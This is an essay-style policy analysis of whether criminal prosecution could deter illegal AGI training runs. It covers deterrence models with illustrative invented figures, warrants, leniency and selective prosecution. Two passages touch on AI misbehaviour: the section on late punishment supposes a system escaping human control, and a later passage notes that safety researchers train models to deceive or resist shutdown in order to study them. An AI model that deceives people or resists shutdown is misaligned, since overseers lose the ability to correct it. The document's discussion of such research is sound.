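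Prosecuting executives may have limits as a deterrent. In *The Limits of Individual Prosecutions in Deterring Corporate Fraud*, Buell (2024) examined more than 100 prosecutions since the 2008 financial crisis. He disputes the common view that the government could deter the worst corporate crimes if it were willing to imprison more managers. His evidence is mostly about financial fraud, where prosecutors have to prove an intention to deceive. An unlicensed training run would be simpler to prove if the records survived, so prosecution might work better for AGI than in the cases he studied.

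Arlen and Kornhauser (2023), in *Battle for Our Souls*, draw on psychology research to argue that law deters people by expressing society's condemnation as well as by threatening punishment. Writing in ProMarket, they add that company liability is vital to this effect, and that governments must reliably detect and punish most offenders. An AGI convention would struggle to meet the last condition because its member states might never learn of a secret training run abroad.

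### A calculation with invented numbers

In the simplest model of deterrence, people break the law if the gain is larger than the chance of conviction multiplied by the penalty. Suppose an AI company with a turnover of $30 billion is considering an illegal training run. Being first to build AGI would be worth $50 billion to it, and the run would raise its chance of being first by 20 percentage points, so the run is worth $10 billion. The maximum fine is 7% of turnover, as for the most serious breaches of the EU's AI Act. The company's chief executive and a scientist at a state laboratory face similar choices:

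| | Company | Executive | State scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from going ahead | $10 billion | $100 million | $550,000 |
| Cost of a conviction | $2.1 billion | $400 million | $5 million |
| Chance of conviction | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Expected penalty | $210 million | $40 million | $5,000 |
| Chance needed to deter | Impossible | Over 25% | Over 11% |

All three would go ahead, but for different reasons. The company would do so even if it were certain to be fined, because the fine is much smaller than the gain. If countries that make up 60% of the market refused to let it sell the model, the gain would fall by about $6 billion, nearly thirty times the expected fine.

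The chance of conviction matters more to the executive than the length of the sentence. Suppose that, of the $400 million, the executive would pay $100 million to avoid five years in prison and $300 million to avoid disgrace and the loss of career and property. Doubling the sentence would raise the expected penalty from $40 million to about $50 million, because the other losses would stay the same. Doubling the chance of conviction would raise it to $80 million. This fits the criminology that Jo and Simmons review, in which the likelihood of punishment generally deters people more than its severity.

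A warrant could deter the executive before any trial. If there is a 50% chance of a warrant, and being unable to travel would cost the executive another $100 million, the risk of a warrant adds $50 million to the expected penalty. A 13% chance of conviction would then deter them, compared with more than 25% without that risk.

The state scientist gains little from the project. Most of the $550,000 is what the scientist would lose by refusing, such as a job and a pension, and in some countries refusing could also mean prison. A fairly small chance of conviction would deter this person, but the government that ordered the work also controls the police. Unless the scientist wants to travel or expects the government to fall, the threat of prosecution is close to zero.

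The numbers are only illustrations, and people rarely calculate like this. The calculation also leaves out any motive except self-interest. An executive who believes that a more dangerous rival will otherwise build AGI first may go ahead even at a much higher risk of prison.

### Punishment that arrives too late

A murder trial may deter later murders, but the first AGI might be built only once, so there might be no later offence to deter. If the system escaped human control, the court might no longer exist. The threat of prison would not add any deterrence in that case, because a developer who accepts a 5% risk of being killed by the system is not going to worry about a trial in the same 5% of cases.

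The threat also weakens if the project succeeds, because the developer's government would then have a very valuable system and strong reason to protect the person who built it. The expected penalty is therefore lowest for the two outcomes that matter most, catastrophe and success, and highest when the system is a disappointment.

Delay weakens the threat further. If the executive discounts future losses by 10% a year, a penalty seven years away counts for about half as much as one today, cutting the expected $40 million to about $20 million. Trials at the International Criminal Court can last that long, while AI developers release better models every few months. Long before the verdict, the developer's rivals would have to decide whether to copy the illegal run.

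These objections apply mainly to offences defined by the harm or the finished system. They are weaker against offences such as smuggling chips or lying to an inspector, which people can commit many times before anyone builds an AGI. Convictions during that period could show other developers that the law is enforced.

### What criminal law could still do

If the law also covers preparation, police could arrest someone before any training began, for hiding a data centre or ordering chips under a false name. A judge could freeze the project's money within days. A regulator can order a company to stop, but a criminal charge gives other countries a basis for extraditing the person who ignores the order.

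A charge can also hurt a project without a conviction. Banks and investors may withdraw, and a wanted executive cannot safely visit customers in countries that might arrest them. Jo, Simmons and Park argue in *Justice v. The Terminator* that the court's warrants can reduce killing by armed groups whose support is already weak. By the same reasoning, a warrant might do more damage to a start-up that is short of money than to a very large company with a loyal government.

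Criminalizing unlicensed training runs may help employees who object to them, even if prosecutors never bring a case. An engineer who refuses to start such a run can say that the order is illegal, which is a stronger objection than saying that it seems unwise. Many whistleblower laws protect people who report a breach of the law but not those who disagree with their employer about risk. The convention should still protect whistleblowers explicitly, since a junior engineer who reported a run might otherwise face charges for having worked on it.

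Criminal law can also influence behavior by expressing norms. Dancy found that countries whose nationals had received more and longer sentences from international courts had less mass violence over time, and he attributes this mainly to the norms that sentences express. But courts often convict people after a war has ended, when violence would probably have fallen anyway.

The case of He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who created the first gene-edited babies, is closer to AI research. Scientists around the world condemned him in November 2018, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison the following year. The sentence came after the children were born, but it confirmed a limit that most of his colleagues already accepted. AI researchers do not agree on a comparable limit, so a first conviction for building AGI might divide them.

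### What it could cost

Developers might hide their work or move it to a country outside the convention. They would then publish less about their models and have fewer outsiders test them, so the remaining projects could be more dangerous than the ones the law stopped. Political scientists have seen something similar in civil wars, where, according to Just Security, leaders who fear the International Criminal Court may avoid peace talks and keep fighting, unless they expect worse punishment at home.

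Leniency could reduce this risk. In 1993 the US Justice Department began to guarantee immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess before an investigation started, and applications rose from about one a year to about one a month. An AGI convention could offer the same immunity to a developer who stopped an illegal training run and disclosed it. Developers could then still avoid punishment, as seems to have been possible in Venezuela in 2018. But some companies might train illegally and confess once they had learned what they wanted.

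Safety research could suffer too. In July 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, in Las Vegas after he gave a talk on weaknesses in the protection of electronic books. His employer sold a program that removed the protection. Prosecutors later dropped the charges against him, and a jury acquitted the company. A month after the arrest, the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson said he had found a serious flaw in a system for protecting digital video but would not publish it, because he feared prosecution when he visited the United States.

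AI safety researchers sometimes train models to deceive people or resist being shut down in order to study these behaviours. An offence based on a computing-power threshold would not affect most of these researchers, since their training runs are usually well below it. An endangerment offence could deter them from this work, especially if a prosecutor could use their own warnings as proof that they knew of the danger.

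Companies face the same problem. If guilt depends on having seen a risk, a manager has a reason not to order the test that might reveal it. Greenberg, a consultant writing about financial crime, warns in *Personal liability* that holding individuals liable may gradually make compliance programmes less effective and less innovative. A convention could reduce this problem by making the tests compulsory and barring prosecutors from using a prompt, honest report against the person who made it.

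Prosecutors might also be selective. Uganda's government referred its own civil war to the International Criminal Court in 2003, and the court has issued warrants only for rebels, although human rights groups also accused the army of crimes. A government could likewise use an AGI offence against its favourite company's competitors, or ask Interpol for a Red Notice against a critic. Developers who expect such favouritism would have less reason to obey the law, because staying close to the government would protect them better than a licence.
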